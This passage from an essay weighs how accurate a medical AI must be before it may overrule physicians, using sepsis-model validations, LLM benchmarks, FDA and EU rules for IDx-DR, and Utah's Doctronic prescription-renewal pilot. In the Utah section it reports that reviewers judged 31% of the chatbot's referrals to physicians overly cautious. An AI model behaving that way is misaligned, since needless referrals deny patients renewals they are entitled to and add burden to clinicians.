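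*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, evaluated the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

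Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's score could partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. A good score obtained that way is no reason to believe an alert about a patient the doctor considers well.

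Later studies showed that Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65. One of those studies found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a single network, so a record may not carry over even to another hospital with the same owner. But Epic's index for predicting when patients will deteriorate was almost as accurate in outside tests (AUC 0.79) as in the company's own (0.80). Only outside testing could have shown which of the two tools would keep its accuracy.

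Epic released a second version in 2022 and let hospitals tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
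|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four health systems, and this time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were reasonably accurate. The alert settings still didn't carry over between systems. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the results also don't show how it performs without tuning. More than 100 health care organizations still used the original version in August 2025, and good evidence about the new one helps them only if they switch.

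### Language models and local rules

A language model can apply one country's medical guidance in another. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which drugs the government subsidizes and which vaccines it recommends for whom. Accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. All 28 models wrongly answered a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, and 25 of them gave the earlier rule. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance.

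These models departed from the Australian consensus by following an older or a foreign one. A doctor in Melbourne could mistake such an answer for independent insight. The remedy is fairly simple. When Epstein supplied the text of the relevant rule, all 28 models answered the vaccine question correctly and 27 got the dose right. Newer models didn't always know the rules better. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57.4% and its predecessor 64.7%, though that difference could be luck.

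Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the answer key alone. One of his answers was out of date, so 19 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule on preventing repeated rheumatic fever. He has since corrected that answer, but no independent reviewer has checked the others.

### Common questions and rare ones

Strength on common questions can also hide weakness on rare ones within a single hospital. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) tested a model that answered questions about patients for a clinical registry. Overall, 89.6% of its answers were right, but its accuracy averaged 84.0% when each of the 232 questions counted equally, because it did better on the questions that came up most. Among questions with at least 20 answers, accuracy ranged from 12% to 100%. The model was good at noting whether a patient had received a drug but much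 worse at working out when something had happened.

The model probably disagrees with physicians most often on the kinds of case where its record is thinnest. When a patient has an ordinary chest infection, the two usually agree. They are more likely to disagree when the model suspects something rare, or when the chart is so unusual that one side has misread it. Suppose the model proposed arteritis against the physicians' advice in only five of the 400 fever cases, and was right in four of them. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Its much larger record on pneumonia hardly narrows that range. The hospital could add cases of other inflamed arteries, but only by assuming the model is about as good at recognizing those.

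Researchers can test models on unfamiliar cases by altering familiar ones. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that simple changes to medical exam questions lowered accuracy by at most 17.3% of its original level. Misleading context in a later turn of the conversation lowered it by more than 30% on average, in models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that inserting false statements lowered smaller models' scores by about seven or eight percentage points, while replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered them by two points or less. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) removed the correct option from some questions, so the right response was to choose none. Accuracy fell substantially for every model but one.

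Rewording alone is less consistently harmful. Epstein reworded 15 questions and found that ten models kept the same answer 67% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Rajesh and colleagues saw no change when they rephrased their short, factual problems.

These results suggest that a record built on clean exam questions will overstate how well a model handles messy charts. They don't show that models are more easily misled than people, since a false statement in a chart can mislead a doctor too. In the case of the feverish woman, a note reading "probable infection" could sway the model to agree with her physicians just when its dissent would have been most useful.

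### Keeping the evidence current

The simplest precaution is to freeze the model version and retest before any upgrade. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* suggests this for hospitals, having found that newer models were better on average but not reliably so. Hospitals should also freeze the instructions, search tools and alert thresholds, since changing any of them changes the system.

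A model can't stay locked forever, because developers retire old models and medical knowledge changes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that models scored lower on medical questions from after 2016 than on older ones, and sometimes gave answers that later evidence had overturned. A locked model will fall further behind unless somebody gives it current guidelines.

When an update comes, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same private set of cases and count the new errors separately from the improvements. It should run each case several times, because a single run can miss declines. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable declines across all their comparisons, but only 87 of them appeared as a change from right to wrong when they compared one answer from each version. The set should include plenty of cases in which the old model rightly contradicted the physicians, since those are the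 answers the hospital most needs to keep.

A clean result still leaves some risk. If the new version spoils a share *r* of the old one's correct answers, the chance of seeing no spoiled answers in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*r* ≈ 3/*n*,

so 300 cases without a new error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. With 30 arteritis cases, the rate could be as high as 10%.

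Monitoring after release detects changes that a fixed test set can't, such as a new kind of patient or changes to a laboratory's tests. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* recommends distinguishing these local changes from the developer's updates, because they may need different checks. Using a model can also raise its score. Wong and colleagues warn that a sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and their study identified sepsis partly by those orders.

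Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the hospital should decide beforehand what result will end the model's permission to depart from consensus. Suppose 20 disagreements each month have a clear winner, and the hospital will withdraw permission if the model wins fewer than 10 of them. A model that still wins 70% in the long run would fall below that minimum by chance in about 2% of months. A model that had slipped to 50% would fall below it at least once within three months about 80% of the time. A higher minimum would catch the decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

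A hospital can withdraw a model's permission for one kind of case, or only until it has tested a replacement, without switching the model off. Any regulatory requirements for an updated device would still apply. A model that has lost permission to order steroids could still flag arteritis to the woman's physicians.

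## What evidence do regulators require before a machine may diagnose alone?

A hospital can largely decide how far to follow a model that advises its physicians. An autonomous diagnostic system, however, issues a result that no clinician reviews first. To sell one in the United States, a company normally has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. In April 2018, the FDA authorized the first such system, IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness.

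IDx-DR analyzes four photographs, two of each eye, which a clinic's own staff can take. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it returns one of two results. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

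A professional photographer then used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients' eyes, along with a scan that shows swelling. Three readers at an independent center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing what IDx-DR had found. The reference standard was still expert opinion, but the experts had much better images than the software.

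The main results were its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flagged, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it cleared:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Floor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues set the floors and targets in advance, after discussions with the FDA. They report that IDx-DR exceeded the targets, and its point estimates did. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target, so the trial didn't establish that true sensitivity is above it. The statistical test used the floors instead, and both confidence intervals are well above those.

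The distance between floor and target largely determines how big such a trial has to be. If the floor is *p*₀ and the true sensitivity is *p*₁, an 85% chance of passing takes about

(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.04 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

patients with the disease. For 75% and 85% that is 149, the number the trial planned for. A floor of 80% would have required about 530, or more than 2,000 participants at the trial's rate of disease.

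The software could read the photographs of 819 (96.1%) of the 852 patients the center had graded. Ten of the other 33 had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%. But the instructions tell clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result, and if the ten count as caught for that reason, sensitivity rises to 88%.

Of the 892 patients who completed the trial, 73 lacked a usable result from either the software or the reading center. Black patients made up 47% of these 73 but only 28% of the patients in the analysis. The paper reports no significant difference by race, yet a simple comparison of those two shares gives a *p* of about 0.001. Clouding of the lens was also far more common among the 73 and may explain part of the gap. The accuracy figures therefore exclude some of the patients who were hardest to test.

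An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. The drop to 87% probably reflects the novice photographers, the less selected patients and a reference standard based on better images than the software received. A regulator who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss three of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 13. Most of the missed cases were milder. Judged by the photographs, 38 patients had disease that threatened their vision, and IDx-DR flagged 37 of them.

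### Why it didn't have to beat ophthalmologists

The trial didn't compare IDx-DR with ophthalmologists. The FDA could have asked for such a comparison in two ways. In a superiority test, a company has to show that its system does better than clinicians. In a non-inferiority test, it has to show that the system is worse by less than an agreed margin. A fixed-threshold test, like the one IDx-DR passed, involves no clinicians at all. If *s* is the system's sensitivity, *h* the clinicians', *δ* the margin and *t* the threshold, the whole 95% interval has to satisfy one of these conditions:

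| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Superiority | *s* − *h* > 0 |
| Non-inferiority | *s* − *h* > −*δ* |
| Fixed threshold | *s* > *t* |

IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 patients with the disease. Suppose ophthalmologists had examined another 198 such patients and found the disease in 168. The software's lead would be 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to +9. The software would fail a superiority test but pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points. If the ophthalmologists had found 188, it would fail both. Its result against the 75% floor would be the same in both cases.

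A fixed minimum standard protects patients when the doctors used for comparison miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes in the usual way had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73%, depending on the study. A tool that found half of all cases would be more sensitive than the ophthalmologists in two of those studies but would still be a poor screening test. A fixed standard also makes sense because many patients have no ophthalmologist to compare the tool with. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend.

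How accurate a system must be depends on what happens after a mistake. In the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA reasons that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a case that the software missed. A false alarm leads to an eye exam that the patient should have had anyway. About 27% of the trial's positive results were false alarms, which would be a serious problem if each one led to surgery.

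The trial didn't record what an eye specialist would have concluded from an ordinary exam, so it has no set of cases where IDx-DR and a specialist disagreed. If an ophthalmologist examines a patient and contradicts IDx-DR, its authorization is no reason to trust the software over the ophthalmologist. Such conflicts are rare, because a positive result sends the patient to a specialist, who makes the decision, and a negative result usually concerns someone whom no specialist has examined recently. The FDA allowed IDx-DR to diagnose without an expert, which requires less evidence than allowing it to overrule one.

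### Later eye systems and updates

The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022 for the same disease. Later devices can use a shorter route, showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Both companies still ran trials comparing their systems' results with a reading center's grades. Innolitics reports that EyeArt's trial had 655 participants, with a sensitivity of 92.9% to 100% and a specificity of 85.2% to 92.0%, depending on the group. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, that system's trial enrolled 531 people and found a sensitivity of 92.98%, against a preset goal of 82%, and a specificity of 91.36%, against a preset goal of 87%.

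The two decimal places in 92.98% are misleading. Innolitics lists only 57 patients with the disease in one of the AEYE-DS analyses, and 53 out of 57 is 92.98%. The 95% interval for that result runs from about 83% to 97%, and its lower end would have fallen below the 82% goal if the system had missed one more patient.

Whether a system meets a threshold also depends on who grades the images and how. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a test of IDx-DR on patients in a Dutch diabetes program in which the software's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. It would therefore meet a 75% minimum only under the first set.

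Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the FDA cleared an updated version of IDx-DR in 2022 based on a retrospective study, which ran the new software on data from the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, almost unchanged. This is a sensible way to check that an update hasn't broken anything, and it spares the company from recruiting another 900 patients. But a developer who can study the old results may also tune the software to them, so the test becomes less informative each time a company reuses it.

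The 2018 authorization already included a protocol that specified which changes would require a new application. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such protocols, called predetermined change control plans, for devices in general. In the plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can release those changes without applying again. This suits a retinal detector that a company retrains on new photographs. A plan for a language model is harder to write, because nobody can list in advance all the answers that an upgrade will change.

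### When the FDA regulates a language model

A language model that advises doctors may not need the FDA's permission. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss. It can't analyze medical images or signals. It has to work from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines, and it has to support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and the software's maker must not intend it to be the main basis for the decision.

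A model that reads the feverish woman's chart and gives her physicians its reasons for suggesting arteritis could meet all four criteria. It would be a device if it analyzed an ultrasound of her arteries, and probably also if it gave the diagnosis directly to her, because software for patients is "generally device territory," according to the CITI Program. The exclusion assumes that physicians review the model's reasons, but the doctors in the ALLIANCE trial showed signs of relying too much on their tool.

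The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now reach the market without FDA review. The day after the revision, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

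As of early December 2026, no general-purpose language model appears to have FDA authorization to diagnose patients by itself. The closest recent decisions concern radiology. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September the FDA cleared software that helps people find abnormalities in chest X-rays. The software is derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In November, software that drafts radiology reports received a breakthrough designation, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation can speed up a review but doesn't permit sale of the product.

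One obstacle is that a testing method built for a single disease doesn't scale well to many. The FDA's rule for retinal software requires accuracy figures for each result the software reports. If a model diagnosed 40 diseases and each needed 149 confirmed cases, the trial would need almost 6,000 sick patients. A hospital that sees five cases of arteritis a year would take about 30 years to supply 149 of them.

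The FDA (2026) is looking for alternatives, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they go on sale. One possibility is to make the devices demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). That would be more practical than 40 separate trials, but medical licensing depends on years of supervised work as well as exams.

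### Europe's two sets of rules

In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent organization, called a notified body, must then check the company's evidence before the software can carry the CE mark. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* notes that IDx-DR has this mark as a class IIa device. Prof. Valmed, the language model in the ALLIANCE trial, also has European certification, but as a tool to support clinicians.

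In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which issues reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the others to radiologists. The worst mistake such a system can make is to clear an X-ray that shows disease. In the English lung cancer study, only the radiology report flagged the X-rays of 22 patients with cancer. If the AI had reported the X-rays it classified as normal by itself, those patients would have lost an early warning. A developer can reduce this risk by having the software clear only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, but this saves radiologists less work.

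The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need a notified body's approval. Companies will have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act doesn't prohibit autonomous diagnosis, because oversight doesn't have to mean that a clinician checks every result. Under the law as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. For now, the device rules set most of the evidence requirements.

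### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has let an AI system take on part of a doctor's job with much less evidence than IDx-DR had. A state office can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot began handling prescription renewals in January 2026. The chatbot verifies the prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A renewal continues a clinician's earlier decision, so it rarely departs from expert consensus, but it can harm a patient who should have stopped taking the drug.

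The proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, whose authors include Doctronic's two founders. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan did in 99.2%. These figures are weak evidence about prescription renewals, because a system that is good at recognizing a sinus infection may still miss that a patient on a blood pressure drug is overdue for a kidney test.

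The agreement was therefore designed to build a relevant record during the program. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and then they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks, whereas IDx agreed before its trial to a rule for what would count as failure. The state can still end Doctronic's program at any time.

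Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one physician agreed with 97% of the recommendations. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only renewals the first physician had questioned. The AI referred the patient to a physician in the other 28% of cases, and the reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

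The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but two physicians can agree because they both missed the same drug interaction. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but a physician had to authorize every renewal, so that record reflects the AI and the physicians working together. If the AI later acts first for 1,000 patients and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.3%.

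Even that evidence may be more limited than planned. Fierce Healthcare says the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement calls for reviewing all of them.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The FDA's role is unsettled. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought its permission, according to ABC News (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The Associated Press reports that the agency has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Utah has meanwhile added pilots with three more companies (Bruce, *Utah's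 AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

### Too little evidence or too much delay

Some critics think regulators ask for too little evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Most of the studies were observational, often with small, homogeneous groups of patients.

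These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. A search can miss trials, and a trial that measures deaths is hardly necessary for software that measures the size of an organ for a radiologist. IDx-DR's trial measured accuracy and didn't follow patients to see whether they kept their sight. But a clinician who checks the output provides some protection against a poorly tested tool, and patients lose that protection when the system works alone.

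Others argue that the demands keep useful tools from patients. Covington reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said it held back innovation. The best evidence that delay harms patients is the number who go without care. Abràmoff and colleagues report that more than 24,000 Americans lose some vision to diabetic retinopathy each year. Among 1,000 unscreened patients like those in the trial, about 240 would have the disease, and IDx-DR would flag about 210 of them. Those 210 stay undiagnosed each year they go without the software or another exam, although most wouldn't go blind in that time.

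But the FDA's review accounts for little of that delay. IDx applied on January 12, 2018, and received authorization 89 days later. The trial enrolled its 900 patients in about seven months, whereas research on the algorithm went back almost two decades. For a tool that looks for one common disease, good prospective evidence is fairly quick to collect.

The FDA may now be willing to wait for evidence until after a product is in use. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot in which generative AI devices can reach patients first and be proven safe later. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for how such devices perform. IDx-DR's manufacturer already accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence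 in retinal care* calls exceptional. Liability gives a company a reason to look for mistakes, but somebody still has to follow up the patients the machine cleared, because otherwise nobody will examine them.

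## How strong a record is enough, and for what kind of departure?

How often a model has to be right before it contradicts experts depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. The FDA could accept a retinal screener that missed 13% of cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, whereas a wrong order for steroids can kill a patient before anyone notices the mistake.

Suppose that following the model instead of the physicians gains *G* when the model is right and costs *L* when the physicians are right. If the model wins a share *w* of the disagreements that one side wins, the average result is *wG* − (1 − *w*)*L*. That is positive only if

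*w* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

If a wrong departure does as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right in more than half of its disagreements with the expert consensus. If the harm is four times the good, it has to be right in more than 80% of them.

The hospital's model won 56 of 80, or 70%. If *L* equals *G*, following it every time would have left the patients better off by 56 − 24 = 32 times *G*. If *L* is four times *G*, it would have left them worse off by 40 times *G*. Two doctors may therefore disagree about whether this record is good enough because they disagree about how much harm the wrong treatment does.

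The formula leaves out the 30 patients for whom the model and the physicians gave different wrong answers. That is fine if both wrong treatments are about equally bad. If the model's treatment would be worse than the physicians' by half of *G* for each of those patients, the gain of 32 shrinks to 17.

For one patient who can't wait, the hospital should use the best estimate of *w*, 70%. But a standing permission covers years of patients, and the hospital can usually collect more data before granting it, so the whole confidence interval should be above the bar. For 56 out of 80, the interval runs from about 59% to 79%, which is above a bar of 50% but not one of 67%.

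### When a person makes the decision

So far the formula assumes that the model's answer decides the treatment. If the model only states its dissent, the result depends on how physicians respond. Suppose they switch to the model's answer in a share *r* of the cases where it is right and *s* of the cases where it is wrong, and reading the dissent costs *k* in time and attention. Speaking up then pays if

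*w* > (*sL* + *k*)/(*sL* + *rG*).

With *L* at four times *G* and *k* at 2% of *G*, the bar varies a lot:

| What happens after the model dissents | Share the model must win |
|---|---|
| Physicians adopt half of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones | 47% |
| Physicians adopt half of its answers, right or wrong | 81% |
| The system acts on its answer itself | 80% |

An AI system can be allowed to depart from expert consensus on a weaker track record when a person makes the final decision, but only if that person can tell good advice from bad. If doctors rely too much on the system, the record it needs is only slightly weaker than if it made the decision itself.

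A model can depart from expert consensus on the weakest track record when its disagreement leads to a test. If the harm of an unnecessary biopsy is a twentieth of the benefit of a correct diagnosis, the model needs to be right only about 5% of the time.

When the system acts by itself, no one is there to stop a mistake, and every hospital that runs the same model may repeat it. If these risks raise *L* to nine times *G*, the bar rises to 90%.

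### Waiting for trials with patient outcomes

Brodeur and colleagues want prospective trials before anyone relies on models like o1. Raj Manrai, a senior author, told Michigan Public that none of the researchers thinks their findings support replacing doctors. In the same report, David Reich of Mount Sinai, who wasn't involved in the research, made the best case for waiting. He said that clinical medicine doesn't usually involve arriving at a tricky diagnosis, and that its outcomes are subtler and more varied. The Nairobi trial supports his point. Experts preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, but those clinicians' patients didn't clearly do better.

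The formula also suggests waiting, because a record of diagnoses can provide an estimate of *w*, but learning *L* and *G* requires following patients after treatment.

However, some doctors are using generative AI without waiting for trials. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Topol writes that generative AI lacks the kind of trials that support image-reading AI. He also cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 doctors in which 35% already used generative AI for direct patient care.

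### Acting on superior accuracy now

In an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone may soon give better care than physicians who use AI. They expect it to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler to critics of the essay. They argue mainly that the current system also harms people, citing an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They compare keeping physicians in charge to insisting on human drivers with automatic safety features. By their figures, those drivers kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

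The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Waymo's record comes from cars that drive themselves on real roads, while medicine has almost no record of language models treating patients by themselves. Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely on studies such as the one at Cedars-Sinai, where judges preferred the AI in about 65% of the visits in which its rating differed from the physician's. If those judgments were correct, that record would justify overruling physicians only where a wrong departure does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. That condition may well hold for sore throats in a virtual clinic, but it is much less likely to hold in an emergency room.

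The essay has a good answer to the Oxford experiment, in which people got little benefit from chatbots. The participants described somebody else's symptoms from a written scenario, and a person who really has the worst headache of her life is unlikely to call it just a bad headache. But that doesn't explain why some participants ignored correct suggestions. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

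The argument against delay is most convincing where there is no physician to overrule. Vota (2025) argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that withholding generative AI from poorer countries will soon be as indefensible as denying any other lifesaving treatment. Vota cites Microsoft's fourfold lead over physicians, which shrank to 2.3-fold when the physicians could use references. But for a patient who would otherwise see nobody, *G* is large, and even a much smaller lead could be enough.

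### Asking for reasons that others can check

Some people doubt that statistics alone could ever be enough, and the philosopher Benjamin Lange takes a milder form of this view. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from an argument that Linda Zagzebski and others have made about human authorities. If someone is reliably more accurate than you, mixing your own reasons with theirs only makes you less accurate, so you should replace your reasons with their verdict. Lange rejects this for AI because a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict has nothing to reason with, and the system may give no sign of uncertainty to warn her of a mistake.

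Lange would still have users defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage. They should hold back if the question lies outside the system's validated area, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence the system plausibly didn't consider. A phone call from the laboratory about bacteria in the woman's blood would be such evidence. The condition about other authorities is harder to apply, because experts disagree with the system in every departure from consensus, and the record was supposed to establish whether those experts are comparably reliable.

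Rodman, another senior author on the *Science* study, and his coauthor Parsons argue that accepting risk and owning the outcome can't pass to an AI, however accurate it becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). No track record could answer that objection. Their argument is a good reason for a person or company to answer for each decision, as IDx-DR's manufacturer does by contract. But it doesn't show that the physician's diagnosis should prevail over the model's, since a doctor can also take responsibility for following the model.

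An AI's reasons are most valuable when they point to a fact about the patient. When o1 connected a patient's worsening condition to a history of lupus, anyone could check the chart for lupus. A fluent explanation that gives no fact to check is much weaker evidence, especially from a system trained to produce fluent text.

### Goldman on choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studies the similar problem of how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can consider their arguments, whether other experts agree, what others think of their competence, their possible biases and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these sources of evidence.

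Goldman argues that novices can score experts because a claim only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Someone who knows no medicine can also see that a patient has recovered. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally find out the track records of the experts they are assessing.

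He also shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. Suppose a physician says "infection" for 80% of patients who have one and 40% of those who don't. His opinion doubles the odds of infection. If an equally accurate colleague examines the patient independently and also says "infection", the odds double again. But if she reads his note and agrees 90% of the time whether he is right or wrong, her agreement doesn't change the odds. The three doctors on the woman's ward may therefore count as little more than one.

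Alice Huang doubts, in *Track Records*, that even correctly scored records solve the problem. Huang simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. The scientists could all see one another's records, and they moved their opinions toward those of the best performers. They ended up less accurate than scientists who ignored one another, because the early leaders were often just lucky and their mistakes spread before the records were long enough to reveal them. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before using the records, they became much more accurate.

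Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes the different objection that people in lasting disputes also disagree about who has been right. He thinks that a record that is easy to interpret has usually settled the dispute already. Hurricane forecasting fits this well, since DeepMind's model won acceptance there in little more than a year.

### When the outcome never arrives

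One of Levy's examples is whether COVID lockdowns did more good than harm. Experts still dispute even how the 2008 recession affected death rates. If a model contradicted most economists on such a question, nobody could estimate *w*, so people willing to follow the model for its superior accuracy could not show that it was more accurate than the economists.

Waiting for outcomes could mean waiting forever. It also leaves in place a consensus that no outcome has tested either.

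Reasons help more here, because economists can check the model's data and arithmetic. If the model persuades them, though, the consensus changes and the model no longer departs from it. When there is no record to consult, the essay *Evaluating expertise* suggests asking what makes an expert accurate. A model could also forecast next quarter's unemployment as part of its argument. An accurate forecast would be some evidence that it understands the economy, but we would have to assume that this skill extends to predicting effects over decades. With only this evidence, a model has good grounds to mention its disagreement but not to act on it.

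### When there are few past disagreements

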